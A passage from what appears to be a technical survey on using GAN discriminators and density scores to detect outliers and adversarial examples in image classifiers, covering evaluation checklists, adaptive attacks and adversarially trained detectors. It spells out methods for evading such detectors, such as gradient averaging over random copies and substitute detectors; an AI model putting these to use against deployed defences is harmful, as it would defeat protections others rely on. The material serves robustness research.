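with $\beta_t$ rising from 0 to 1. At the start, the vectors ignore the test image $x$. By the end, they concentrate on those that reproduce it best. Each step multiplies a running weight by the ratio of the new unnormalised density to the old one, and the average final weight estimates $p_g(x)$. Friedman and Weiss used 500 steps and four runs per image. The logarithm of such an estimate tends to be too low, but in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, their 2024 paper, the estimates for most CIFAR-10 images had settled by 500 steps.

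The outliers were single-colour images and rescaled house numbers. Every GAN's density had an AUROC below 0.5, so it ranked outliers as more probable than legitimate images more often than not. A simple baseline, the pixel distance to the nearest training image, beat the GANs in every case.

Pixel distance is a modest baseline because it also favours flat images. If the pixels of two unrelated images have the same mean and variance $s^2$, the average squared distance between the images is $2s^2$ per pixel. A uniform grey image at that mean is only $s^2$ from either. In the 2024 paper, nearest-neighbour detection always beat chance when it used LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features.

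To find out what the generators' densities measured, Friedman and Weiss compared them with those of a much simpler model. They cut images into separate patches of 8×8 pixels and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the patches, treating each patch as independent of the others. A CIFAR-10 image has 16 such patches, and shuffling them doesn't change the density this model gives the image. The table shows how closely the two densities agreed on CIFAR-10. It also gives each GAN's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality (lower is better).

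| GAN | FID | Correlation with the patch model |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 107.7 | 0.80 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 53.9 | 0.84 |
| BigGAN | 8.7 | 0.95 |
| ICRGAN | 7.4 | 0.96 |
| ContraGAN | 6.0 | 0.96 |
| ReACGAN | 3.9 | 0.96 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1.9 | 0.96 |

GANs that produced better images agreed more closely with the patch model, but their densities were no more useful for detection. On ImageNet, the correlation with the patch model was 0.87 for BigGAN and 0.92 for StyleGAN-XL. StyleGAN-XL and the patch model gave the highest density to the same 20 CIFAR-10 test images.

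The noise assumption may contribute to this. Assuming Gaussian noise means measuring fit by squared pixel error, and a generator can reproduce a flat image with little error even if it would never produce one by chance. But Friedman and Weiss report similar results with a distance measure that better matches human perception, so pixel error is unlikely to be the only cause.

### What this implies for a discriminator

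These experiments measured the generator's density, not the discriminator's score, and the implications depend on how a detector uses the GAN.

If the detector uses the logit, the result could even help it. The ideal logit subtracts the generator's log-density, so a generator density that is too high on blank images lowers their score. A preference for smooth images that both densities share would also partly cancel. But as the Gaussian example shows, a high density at a blank image does not mean that the generator produces blank images. The discriminator may never have trained on anything similar, so it could give blank images a high or low score.

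The outlook is much worse for a detector that adds the generator's log-density back to the logit to recover the density of real data. In the 2024 paper, StyleGAN-XL's density came to 7.27 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 2.99 for a diffusion model. The ideal logit, averaged over real images, is the KL divergence from the data to the generator. If both figures are accurate, this divergence is at least

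$$(7.27 - 2.99) \times 3072 \times \ln 2 \approx 9{,}100 \text{ nats}.$$

Single classifiers became unreliable at around 20 nats in experiments by Rhodes and colleagues, so a discriminator is very unlikely to estimate a correction of this size accurately.

Training a critic with an entropy bonus pushes its output toward the log-density of real data, so even a perfect critic could give high scores to atypical images, as the Gaussian does. The critic also learns this log-density only if its generator matches the data distribution, and realistic samples are poor evidence that it does.

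The evidence is most relevant to detectors that use reconstruction error. In the 2024 paper, StyleGAN-XL could reproduce its own images almost exactly, but its error on training images was about ten times larger than on its own. A version trained on photographs of herons reproduced many sports cars as well as herons, and it reproduced single-colour images better. For most of the GANs, a detector that flagged images by their distance from the nearest image the generator could make did worse than chance.

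### Tests of the discriminator itself

Choi, Jang and Alemi tested Wasserstein critics directly. After training each GAN, they froze the generator and trained the critic for another 4,000 steps, so that it had a fixed target. These are its AUROCs, with a dash where they did not run the test:

| Outliers | Critic for MNIST | Critic for Fashion-MNIST | Critic for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
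| Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Letters (notMNIST) | 0.93 | 0.18 | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | – | – | 0.68 |
| Faces (CelebA) | – | – | 0.57 |
| Other photographs (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.49 |
| Images flipped upside down | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The MNIST critic caught nearly all uniform noise but almost no Gaussian noise, so reversing its score would not fix it. The CIFAR-10 critic did much better on house numbers than a flow's likelihood, which had an AUROC of 0.075, but much worse than the flow on ImageNet photographs, where the flow reached 0.938. So a critic can be a weak detector even if it avoids the best-known failure of density models.

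In two dimensions, Choi, Jang and Alemi found that each of four discriminators had a boundary that passed along one side of the data without enclosing it. The boundaries ran in different directions, so the discriminators' outputs were similar near the data and differed elsewhere. This suggests using the variance among several networks' outputs to detect outliers. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for faces from 0.57 to 0.74 but lowered it for house numbers from 0.68 to 0.62. The paper reports larger gains on Fashion-MNIST, but all eight of those AUROCs are identical to figures it gives elsewhere for a different detector, so the Fashion-MNIST results may be a copying error.

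The other direct test used movement data instead of images. An ankle exoskeleton is a powered brace that helps its wearer walk, but it can trip them if it pushes at the wrong moment. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) wanted theirs to switch off during unfamiliar movements, so they trained several detectors on sensor recordings of nine people walking and jogging. One was a standard GAN, whose discriminator output was used to score each one-second window of data.

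The best detector was an ensemble of seven networks that predicted how far the wearer was through a stride and flagged movements on which they disagreed. Another ensemble needed no labels because it predicted a quantity computed from the sensor readings. The comparison also included a one-class support vector machine, a classical method that draws a boundary around the training data. The table gives results for three new people. Its detection rate is the paper's recall, and its false positive rate is that recall minus the paper's J-statistic.

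| Detector | AUROC | Unfamiliar movements caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble predicting stride | 0.993 | 96.2% | 3.9% |
| Ensemble predicting a sensor quantity | 0.988 | 99.4% | 28.5% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.982 | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| GAN discriminator | 0.929 | 68.7% | 5.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.909 | 94.7% | 36.2% |

The discriminator flagged jogging as unfamiliar, although jogging was well represented in its training data. It was also the hardest network to tune, because it tended to overpower the generator. Tourk and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its slope, updating it less often and lowering its learning rate. Many of the unfamiliar movements it missed most often were absent from the data they had used for tuning, which suggests that their settings suited the outliers in that data.

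Every threshold was set to flag 0.5% of the training data, but the actual false positive rates were at least seven times higher. This is another reason to set thresholds on held-out inputs. The comparison with the support vector machine also needs some caution, because its AUROC was 0.486 with default settings and rose only after tuning with known outliers.

### What a perfect density would still miss

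A score can pass every test on ordinary outliers and still miss attacks that stay on the data manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample to Feinman and colleagues' argument that an attack must leave the manifold if it preserves the true label. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere a point is on.

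"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, and found no errors among 20 million new points. It then attacked the network with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so the true label never changes. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

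All points on the same sphere have the same density. A detector that used the exact density would therefore give each attacked point the same score as the original, and its AUROC would be 0.5. A score that uses the predicted class could do better, because a point on the inner sphere has zero density under the outer class. But anyone who knew the exact density of each class could classify the points without the network.

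The attack succeeds because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier correctly labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If we treat this expression as the limit itself, as they do in their plots, a classifier with a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions can have an average distance of at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate below two in a million.

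This does not rule out robust classification, even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that classifies them almost perfectly under attack. The bound also does not carry over directly to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images but lies at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer to typical digits than that error rate required.

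*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirmed experimentally that most standard attacks on real images leave the manifold, which supports using density to detect them. It also found adversarial examples on the manifold, including on approximate manifolds learned by generative models, and showed that resistance to these examples is associated with better accuracy on new data. On-manifold examples are therefore best understood as ordinary classifier mistakes that an attacker has searched for, and improving the classifier is a more promising remedy than adding a density detector.

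An attacker can also deliberately seek out adversarial inputs that lie on the data manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites work that uses a generative model to make such attacks. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) suppresses the off-manifold part of an attack, within the same budget, to fool classifiers that the attacker cannot inspect.

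### Tests to run first

The following tests need only clean data and simple edits, and each points to a different fault.

| Test inputs | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| New clean images, compared with training images | If the training images score higher, the discriminator has memorised them. |
| Single-colour images, and real images faded towards grey | High scores mean that the score rewards smoothness or low contrast. Flagging very high scores may help. |
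| Uniform and Gaussian noise | Training has not fixed the score far from the data. The discriminator needs more varied examples to reject. |
| Real images with their 8×8 patches shuffled | If they score like the originals, the score reflects local texture and ignores how the parts fit together. |
| An unrelated dataset, such as house numbers for CIFAR-10 | The score does not reflect what the image shows. |
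| Mirror images of photographs | The AUROC should be close to 0.5. A much higher figure suggests that the score depends on quirks of the training set. |
| Real images with random noise at the attacker's budget | The score may be too insensitive to register small departures from the manifold. |

The tests should compare the discriminator with at least three baselines: the distance to the nearest training image in a network's features, the patch model, and the classifier's highest class probability. If one of them does as well, the GAN adds work without improving detection. A high correlation with the patch model would mean that the discriminator has learned little beyond local texture. Training the GAN several times with different random starting weights would also show how much the AUROC varies. If it varies a lot, one good result may be luck, and an ensemble is worth trying before more tuning.

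## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A discriminator score that ranks ordinary outliers correctly can still fail against an attacker who tries to raise it. The discriminator is a neural network, so an attacker with a copy of it can compute the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, just as PGD does for a classifier's loss. GAN training uses this gradient to improve the generator, while the attacker uses it to change a single image.

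An attacker who knows the detector could evade it even if it used the exact density. In the idealised images with pixel noise of 0.05, an attack of 8/255 per pixel lowers the log-density by about 605 nats if it ignores the noise already in the image. An attacker who knows the density can cancel some of that noise, because the gradient of the log-density shows which way to move each pixel. Cancelling noise in every pixel within the same budget would raise the log-density by about 1,030 nats. So an attacker who uses 37% of the pixels to remove noise and the other 63% to fool the classifier leaves the density roughly unchanged.

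### Attackers and their goals

How well a detector holds up depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and is unaware of the detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its builder trained it, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data.
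- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights as well.

A detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker needs no further testing, and one that resists the perfect-knowledge attacker should resist the others too. Testing against the limited-knowledge attacker matters when a detector resists the first but not the second. This attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data, create images that fool it, and use them against the real one. Carlini and Wagner tried this on MNIST with two copies of a detector network, each trained on half the data. Of the images that fooled one copy, 84% also fooled the other. Making the changes to the images 28% larger raised this to 98%, so keeping the weights secret gave little protection.

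Papers often call an attacker "white-box" or "grey-box", and the reader has to check whether the term refers to the classifier or the detector. Boughdiri and colleagues call their attacker white-box because it has full access to the classifier, but their attacks are zero-knowledge with respect to the detector.

The attacker's goal matters too. To evade a detector of adversarial examples, an image has to fool the classifier and score above the detector's threshold, while an unfamiliar input only has to score above the threshold to evade an OOD detector. An attacker may instead try to cause false alarms by lowering the scores of legitimate inputs until the detector rejects them. This doesn't require fooling the classifier, and it could block a particular user's images or create so many alarms that reviewers stop checking them.

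An attacker can raise the scores of bad inputs while also lowering those of good ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that this effectively doubles the attacker's budget, and they consider attacking only one of the two groups more realistic. An evaluation should report results for each attack goal separately, since a detector can resist one and fail against another.

### Combining the two networks in one objective

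To test evasion by a perfect-knowledge attacker, an evaluator searches for a change $\delta$ that satisfies both conditions at once. A common way to do so is to minimise a weighted sum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L_t(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\max\big(\tau - s(x+\delta),\,0\big).$$

Here $L_t$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong class $t$ that the evaluator has chosen, $s$ is the detector's score, $\tau$ is its threshold, and $\lambda$ is the detector's weight in the sum. PGD can minimise this sum directly. The second term is zero while the image passes the detector, so PGD then works on lowering $L_t$. To test false alarms, the evaluator drops the first term and lowers the scores of legitimate images.

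With a GAN discriminator, $s$ should be the logit. The slope of the probability $D$ with respect to the logit is $D(1-D)$, which is 0.000045 at a logit of −10. An attack on the probability can therefore stall on an image that the discriminator confidently rejects, making the detector look robust even though an attack on the logit would have worked.

Carlini and Wagner had a similar problem with a detector that switches off random units in the classifier and measures how much its predictions vary. Their attack's first objective used this measure directly, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They traced the failure to the measure's use of probabilities instead of logits. They then rewrote the objective so that many copies of the classifier, each with random units switched off, all had to give the same wrong answer, and 98% of attacks succeeded.

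The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to set. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe attacks that push the detector's score far past the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. They call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses part of its budget on a condition the image already meets. A weight that works at the end of the search may be wrong at the start, so in the worst case no fixed value works throughout.

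Their remedy is to drop the weighted sum and target only one network at each step, either the classifier or the detector, depending on which the image doesn't yet fool. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step would undo the one before, so a second version removes the part of the step that would affect the other network. These attacks reduced the accuracy of four classifiers with published detectors to 0%, with an AUROC below 0.5 for every detector. One of these detectors had been reported to let through only 2% of attacks, but the new attack succeeded every time under the same budget and at a 5% false positive rate.

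### What happened to published detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack and measured a detector's value by how much more an image had to change to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

| Detector | Dataset | Attacks caught when the attacker was unaware of it | Size of change needed to evade it, relative to no detector |
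|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on clean and attacked images | MNIST | 98% | 1.1 times |
| Network that reads the classifier's internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, at 28% false positives | 1.3 times |
| Variation under random switching-off | MNIST | 75% | 1.8 times |
| Variation under random switching-off | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 5 times |

The detectors that did worst were themselves neural networks, which is a concern for discriminators because they are neural networks too. Carlini and Wagner are not surprised by this result, since a method that can fool one network can usually fool two. The randomised detector was the hardest to evade, but the changes needed to evade it on CIFAR-10 images were still invisible, even at five times the usual size.

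Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector was among the ten. On MNIST, it nearly doubled how much an attacker had to change an image. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attacks that did not target it, because 80% of attacked images had a higher estimated density than the originals. This is the weakness suspected earlier, when the density under the wrong class rose as an attack progressed.

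A detector based on PixelCNN, a much better density model, did no better against an attacker who knew about it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) repeated Song and colleagues' PixelCNN test on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. They flagged every image that PixelCNN needed more than 4.68 bits per dimension to encode. At a 1% false positive rate, this caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD attacks. When they added the image's likelihood under PixelCNN to the attack's objective, the same detector caught none.

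The new attacked images had higher likelihoods than the natural images they were made from, much as in the idealised calculation. Adding a second threshold to flag unusually high likelihoods might catch some of these images, but an attacker who knew about it could aim for a likelihood between the two thresholds.

The best evidence on GAN discriminators comes from tests of OpenGAN, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues included as a baseline. They trained it with CIFAR-10 as the legitimate data and attacked its score with 10-step PGD. The figures are AUROCs averaged over eight outlier datasets.

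| Images under attack | Pixels, 4/255 | Pixels, 8/255 | Features, 4/255 | Features, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Legitimate images | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.521 | 0.473 |
| Outliers | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Both | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.318 | 0.266 |

An attack can push the AUROC below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Suppose legitimate scores average 0 and outlier scores average −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. An attacker who raises every outlier's score by 2 lowers the AUROC to 0.5. Raising the scores by 4 lowers it to 0.08, because most outliers then score higher than most legitimate inputs. An AUROC of 0.000 means that practically every outlier scores higher than every legitimate input. Reversing the score would not help the defender, because it would let unmodified outliers through and the attacker could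 reverse the attack too.

The pixel discriminator failed at half the usual budget, whichever images the attack changed. The feature discriminator did better, but its results may overstate its robustness. Doubling the budget barely lowered its AUROC when the attack changed only one kind of image, which may mean that the 10-step search had stalled. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested more steps on three other detectors but not on OpenGAN. The feature discriminator's AUROC of 0.266 is therefore best read as an upper limit on its AUROC against a stronger attack.

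Detectors that don't use a GAN can also have this weakness. In the same tests, using a large modern classifier's highest class probability as the detection score gave an AUROC of 0.975, which fell to 0.002 when both kinds of image were attacked.

These attacks changed only the OOD detector's score. To get an adversarial example past a discriminator, an attacker must also fool the classifier within the same perturbation budget, which is harder. But the attacker starts from a real image that already scores well and only has to keep the score from falling.

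### Mistakes that make a detector look robust

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the search missed it, so a model's measured robustness is only an upper bound on its true robustness. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two the model's *obscurity* to that attack. Several common mistakes widen this gap.

An attack that targets only the classifier isn't designed to change the detector's score much, so it can make a detector look more robust than it is. Open-Set Adversarial Defense (OSAD), a detector of unfamiliar images, was originally tested this way. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared that test with an attack on the detector itself, changing legitimate CIFAR-10 images in both cases. OSAD's AUROC was 0.827 without an attack, 0.813 when the attack targeted the classifier, and 0.544 when it targeted the detector.

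An attack with too few steps can miss a detector's weaknesses. Ten steps were enough to find those of OSAD and one other detector, but a third detector's AUROC kept falling until 50 steps. The evaluator should therefore keep increasing the number of steps until the result stops changing, and repeat the attack from several random starting points.

A small attack budget can make a detector look more robust than it is. Some earlier evaluations on CIFAR-10 allowed changes of only 1/255, or attacked only the outliers. OSAD's AUROC fell from 0.696 to 0.544 when the budget for attacking legitimate images rose from 4/255 to 8/255. Plotting the result against the budget is more informative than reporting one figure. It also helps check the attack, which is broken if the detector still works when the budget is large enough to turn any image into any other.

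Trying several values of $\lambda$ helps, but the evaluator should also examine the failed attacks. If many of them pass the detector by a wide margin but don't fool the classifier, or fool the classifier by a wide margin but don't pass the detector, the objective is at fault because it wastes the attack's budget on a test the image already passes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that some objectives are poor proxies for success, so even finding their optimum can produce an image that fails.

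In OpenGAN's published procedure, batch statistics leak information between images, so an image's score can depend on the others in its batch. This affects attacks as well as ordinary tests, because an image optimised in one batch may get a different score in another. The attack should use the same fixed statistics as the detector.

Testing a detector only on MNIST can be misleading. Carlini and Wagner found that one detector worked on MNIST because pixels at the edge of a digit image are almost always exactly zero, and attacks had made them slightly positive. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and photographs have no such border. A discriminator trained on MNIST could easily learn to rely on the same difference.

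Evaluations that include an adaptive attack can still make these mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which included an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one with known tools. The original evaluations had often reused an attack designed for another defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and recommend starting with the simplest attack on the whole system and making it more complex only if it fails.

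To attack a discriminator that works on features, an attacker can take a real image of another class and change the input until its features at some inner layer match those of that image. If the match is close, a discriminator that receives only those features must give the two images nearly the same score.

Results should state the detector's false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of legitimate inputs. Bryniarski and colleagues report the attacker's success rate at a 5% false positive rate, counting an attack as successful only if it fools both the classifier and the detector. A 94% success rate could therefore mean that every image fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6%, or that 94% fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of those.

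### Three GAN detectors against the checklist

The table applies these checks to Cowboy, the AC-GAN detector and AEGIS, whose creators all reported good results.

| Check | Cowboy | AC-GAN detector | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the classifier alone | Five methods | FGSM and two versions of Carlini–Wagner | Five main methods, plus combinations |
| Attack aimed at the detector | None | One, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | None |
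| Attack through a substitute detector | None | None | None |
| Attempt to cause false alarms | None | None | None |
| Budget | Not in the main text | Several sizes | Not stated |
| Detection rate at a stated false positive rate | None | Yes, at 14% in the test aimed at the detector | Yes, at 3.8% for the discriminator alone |

Santhanam and Grnarova aimed all their attacks at the classifier, so Cowboy's results apply only to a zero-knowledge attacker. Their plots also include altered images that failed to fool the classifier, which a detector doesn't need to catch, so the plots don't show how well the score separates successful attacks from clean images. An attacker who knows the detector can compute the gradients of Cowboy's score directly, because its discriminator is a plain convolutional network that works on pixels. The most similar detector that has been tested is the pixel version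 of OpenGAN, and there is little reason to expect Cowboy to do better.

Cowboy's cleaning step would be harder to attack because it runs 5,000 steps of optimisation, and ordinary gradients don't pass easily through such a long process. But a defence that obstructs gradients can still be broken. *PixelDefend* also optimises each image before classification, and Uesato and colleagues' version of it kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack from the original evaluation. When they instead estimated the gradient by making small random changes to the input and observing the output, accuracy fell to 10%.

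Wang and colleagues attacked their own detector. They combined the Carlini–Wagner loss with the discriminator's two probabilities and used PGD to keep the change within a fixed size. Defeating the classifier and the detector together took larger changes and more steps than defeating the classifier alone. Every image gets through when the change is unlimited, but this is little evidence about the detector, because such an attacker could submit a real photograph of the target class. The success rates at fixed limits matter more, but the paper gives them only in a plot.

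A better attack would probably need smaller changes, because the objective used probabilities instead of logits and a single weight of 5, which Wang and colleagues chose by a search at one small perturbation size. As printed, the formula *minimises* the discriminator's probabilities, which would make an image easier to detect. This is probably a misprint, since every image eventually evaded the detector, but anyone repeating the test should check the sign.

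Wang and colleagues also argue that their detector takes much less computation to run than the attack, which needs hundreds of steps per image. Those steps would slow down an attacker who had to respond in real time, but most attackers can prepare images in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues needed only minutes on a single graphics processor for their CIFAR-10 attacks.

AEGIS was tested on the widest range of attacks, but none of them took the detector into account. Its tests with images made to fool other classifiers don't cover a limited-knowledge attacker, who would build a substitute for the detector as well as the classifier. Its tests on combined attacks can't replace an evasion test either, because an attack can be new to the detector without being designed to evade it.

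An evaluator would have to attack AEGIS as a whole. AEGIS bases its final decision on randomly altered copies of the input, and some of its steps, such as counting how often the predicted class changes, have no useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues describe standard ways around both obstacles. An attacker can average the gradient over many random copies and substitute a smooth approximation for any step without a useful gradient. The nearest precedent is Carlini and Wagner's test of a randomised detector, which suggests that the random copies could force an attacker to make larger changes, but not that those changes would be visible.

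## Training the detector against attacks

Most of the detectors that adaptive attacks defeated were never trained on such attacks. Adversarial training adds them by generating attacks against the current network at every step, then updating the network to score the attacked inputs correctly. Training a discriminator this way makes it harder to evade, but independent tests have found less robustness than the original tests did.

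### One detector for each class

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) adds a separate detector for each class of an ordinary classifier. If the classifier labels an input as a cat, only the cat detector scores it, and the system flags the input if the score is below a threshold. The cat detector therefore only has to separate real cats from images of other things that an attacker has altered until the classifier labels them as cats.

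The detector for class $k$, written $h_k$, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(h_k(x+\delta),0)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in k}\big[L(h_k(x),1)\big],$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy, with a target of 0 for attacked images and 1 for genuine members of the class. PGD approximates the inner maximum. It takes a picture of a dog, say, and alters it until the cat detector rates it as highly as the budget allows.

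An exact version would consider only changes that also make the classifier output "cat". Yin and colleagues drop this condition, so training doesn't need the classifier. A maximum over a larger set of changes can't be smaller, so the objective above is an upper bound on the exact one.

The method perturbs only images from outside the class. An attacker who wants to pass an image off as a cat has no reason to start with a real cat image. But an attacker who wants to cause false alarms would perturb real cat images to lower their scores. The training objective doesn't include such attacks, so it gives no reason to expect the detector to resist them.

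### PGD in the generator's place

This objective has the same form as a GAN's. The detector is the discriminator, and PGD replaces the generator, making imitations of the class from images of other classes instead of from noise. Yin and colleagues point out that the GAN convergence result also holds here if the perturbations are unlimited. The attacked images could then match the class's distribution exactly, and the best detector would output 1/2 everywhere. Limiting the perturbations prevents an exact match, so the detector's score can still carry information about density.

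In a one-dimensional example, the class follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other inputs form two equal groups with the same spread, centred at −4 and 4. If the attacker can move each input by up to 2, the attacked inputs gather around −2 and 2, and the best logit is approximately $2-\log\cosh 2x$. This peaks at 0 and falls on both sides, so it ranks inputs exactly as the class density does, and it is 5.3 nats higher at 0 than at 3. If the limit is 4, the attacker can move both groups onto the class, and the logit becomes flat.

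The example also needs other inputs on both sides. If the only other group is at 4, a limit of 2 gives a best logit of $2-2x$, which is highest for extreme negative inputs. A discriminator has the same flaw when its generator's samples lie to one side of the data. A CIFAR-10 class has nine other classes to be compared with, but they may not lie in every direction from it.

Yin and colleagues tested the density claim on small problems. They drew 500 points from two narrow clusters on a line, and the trained detector's output recovered both peaks, whereas ordinary training learned only a boundary. A follow-up, *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2020), makes the weaker claim that this kind of training learns an energy function that models where the data lie, but not how dense they are there. Such a function can reject inputs that lie outside the data,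 but there is no reason to expect it to rank common and rare images correctly.

If each logit is a log-density up to a shared constant, the detectors can also classify inputs. The "generative classifier" picks the class whose detector gives the highest logit and rejects the input if that logit is too low. Separate training doesn't ensure that the constants match, so comparing logits across classes relies on the assumption that they do.

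### How well it worked, and how far a better attack got

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the ten detectors had AUROCs from 0.789 for cats to 0.955 for cars, averaging 0.894. Each AUROC measures how well a detector separates clean images of its class from attacked images of other classes. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 500 lowered the aeroplane detector's AUROC only from 0.923 to 0.920. Yin and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 models by performance on the test images, and say they therefore make no claim about generalisation.

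Their experiments show that a detector trained against attacks with coarse steps can perform worse against attacks with finer steps. They trained two detectors with ten-step attacks at a budget of 2/255, one using steps of 0.5 on the 0–255 scale and the other using steps of 1.0. The detector trained with steps of 1.0 had an AUROC of 0.997 against an attack with steps of 0.5, but 0.885 against 40 steps of 0.1. The detector trained with steps of 0.5 had an AUROC of 0.989 against the finer attack. Coarse steps produce images that are close to noise, and a detector can learn to recognise the noise instead of the class.

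Training with a larger perturbation budget also takes longer and can lower performance on clean images. At 2/255, the detector became robust within a few thousand iterations, with no loss of performance on clean images. At 8/255, training had not converged after 20,000 iterations, and the AUROC on clean images fell from 0.997 to 0.991. The generative classifier also runs about ten times slower than a single network because it uses ten separate ones.

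To compare their detector with earlier ones, Yin and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to change an image to evade detection at a 5% false positive rate. They calculated the size of the change as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Best earlier detector in Carlini and Wagner's tests | Asymmetrical training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 5.65 |
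| CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The figures are averages, and Yin and colleagues call them imprecise because the smallest change was difficult to find. A weak search inflates such averages because it finds larger changes than the attacker needs. On MNIST, the attack used to compute the 5.65 figure succeeded on only 94.6% of images.

They also attacked the classifier and detectors together. While the classifier was still correct, the attack tried to make it misclassify the input. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack raised the highest logit among the detectors for the wrong classes. The formula for this objective shows that it can target the wrong detector. If the classifier now predicts "truck", only the truck detector matters, but the attack may be raising the dog detector's logit. The attack on the generative classifier has a similar weakness, because it raises the logits of wrong classes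 without lowering the logit of the right one.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this defence and twelve others in 2020. Using a better attack objective, and with the detector flagging 5% of clean images, they cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% for the classifier with detectors and from 55% to 37% for the generative classifier. Robust accuracy here is the share of attacked images that the system either rejects or classifies correctly.

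Both figures stayed above zero because the detectors had trained against attacks on themselves. Their robustness didn't depend on the gradient being hard to follow, so a better attack objective recovered only what the original attack had wasted. The version with a separate classifier did worse, probably because an attacker can fool that classifier at will and still have most of the perturbation budget left to fool one detector. The generative classifier's 37% is still no improvement on ordinary adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier that Yin and colleagues used for comparison kept about 47% accuracy at the same budget without rejecting any inputs, although against a different attack.

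Later work on this method has moved away from detection. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains one network as both a robust classifier and an energy model, again using PGD to generate the images to reject. Its main goals are robust classification and image generation.

### An adversarially trained discriminator

Azizmalayeri and colleagues kept the generator. Their adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) extends OpenGAN, which trains a discriminator on a classifier's features to reject both real outliers and generated ones. Its objective is

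$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\log \min_{x^*} D(F(x^*))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{x^*} D(F(x^*))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big],$$

where $x^*$ ranges over all images within the budget of $x$, $F$ extracts features and $\alpha = 0.5$. PGD lowers the scores of legitimate images and raises those of real outliers, and the discriminator trains to resist both.

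Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't attack the generated samples during training. The generator already adjusts these samples to fool the discriminator, and the researchers feared that a further attack would make GAN training less stable. Their generator produces features instead of images because an early version that attacked legitimate images made the discriminator so easy to fool that training put little pressure on the generator to vary its output.

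The extractor $F$ comes from an adversarially trained classifier, and the CIFAR-10 ablations show how much this matters. Their results are AUROCs averaged over eight outlier datasets, under 100-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Version | No attack | Legitimate images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
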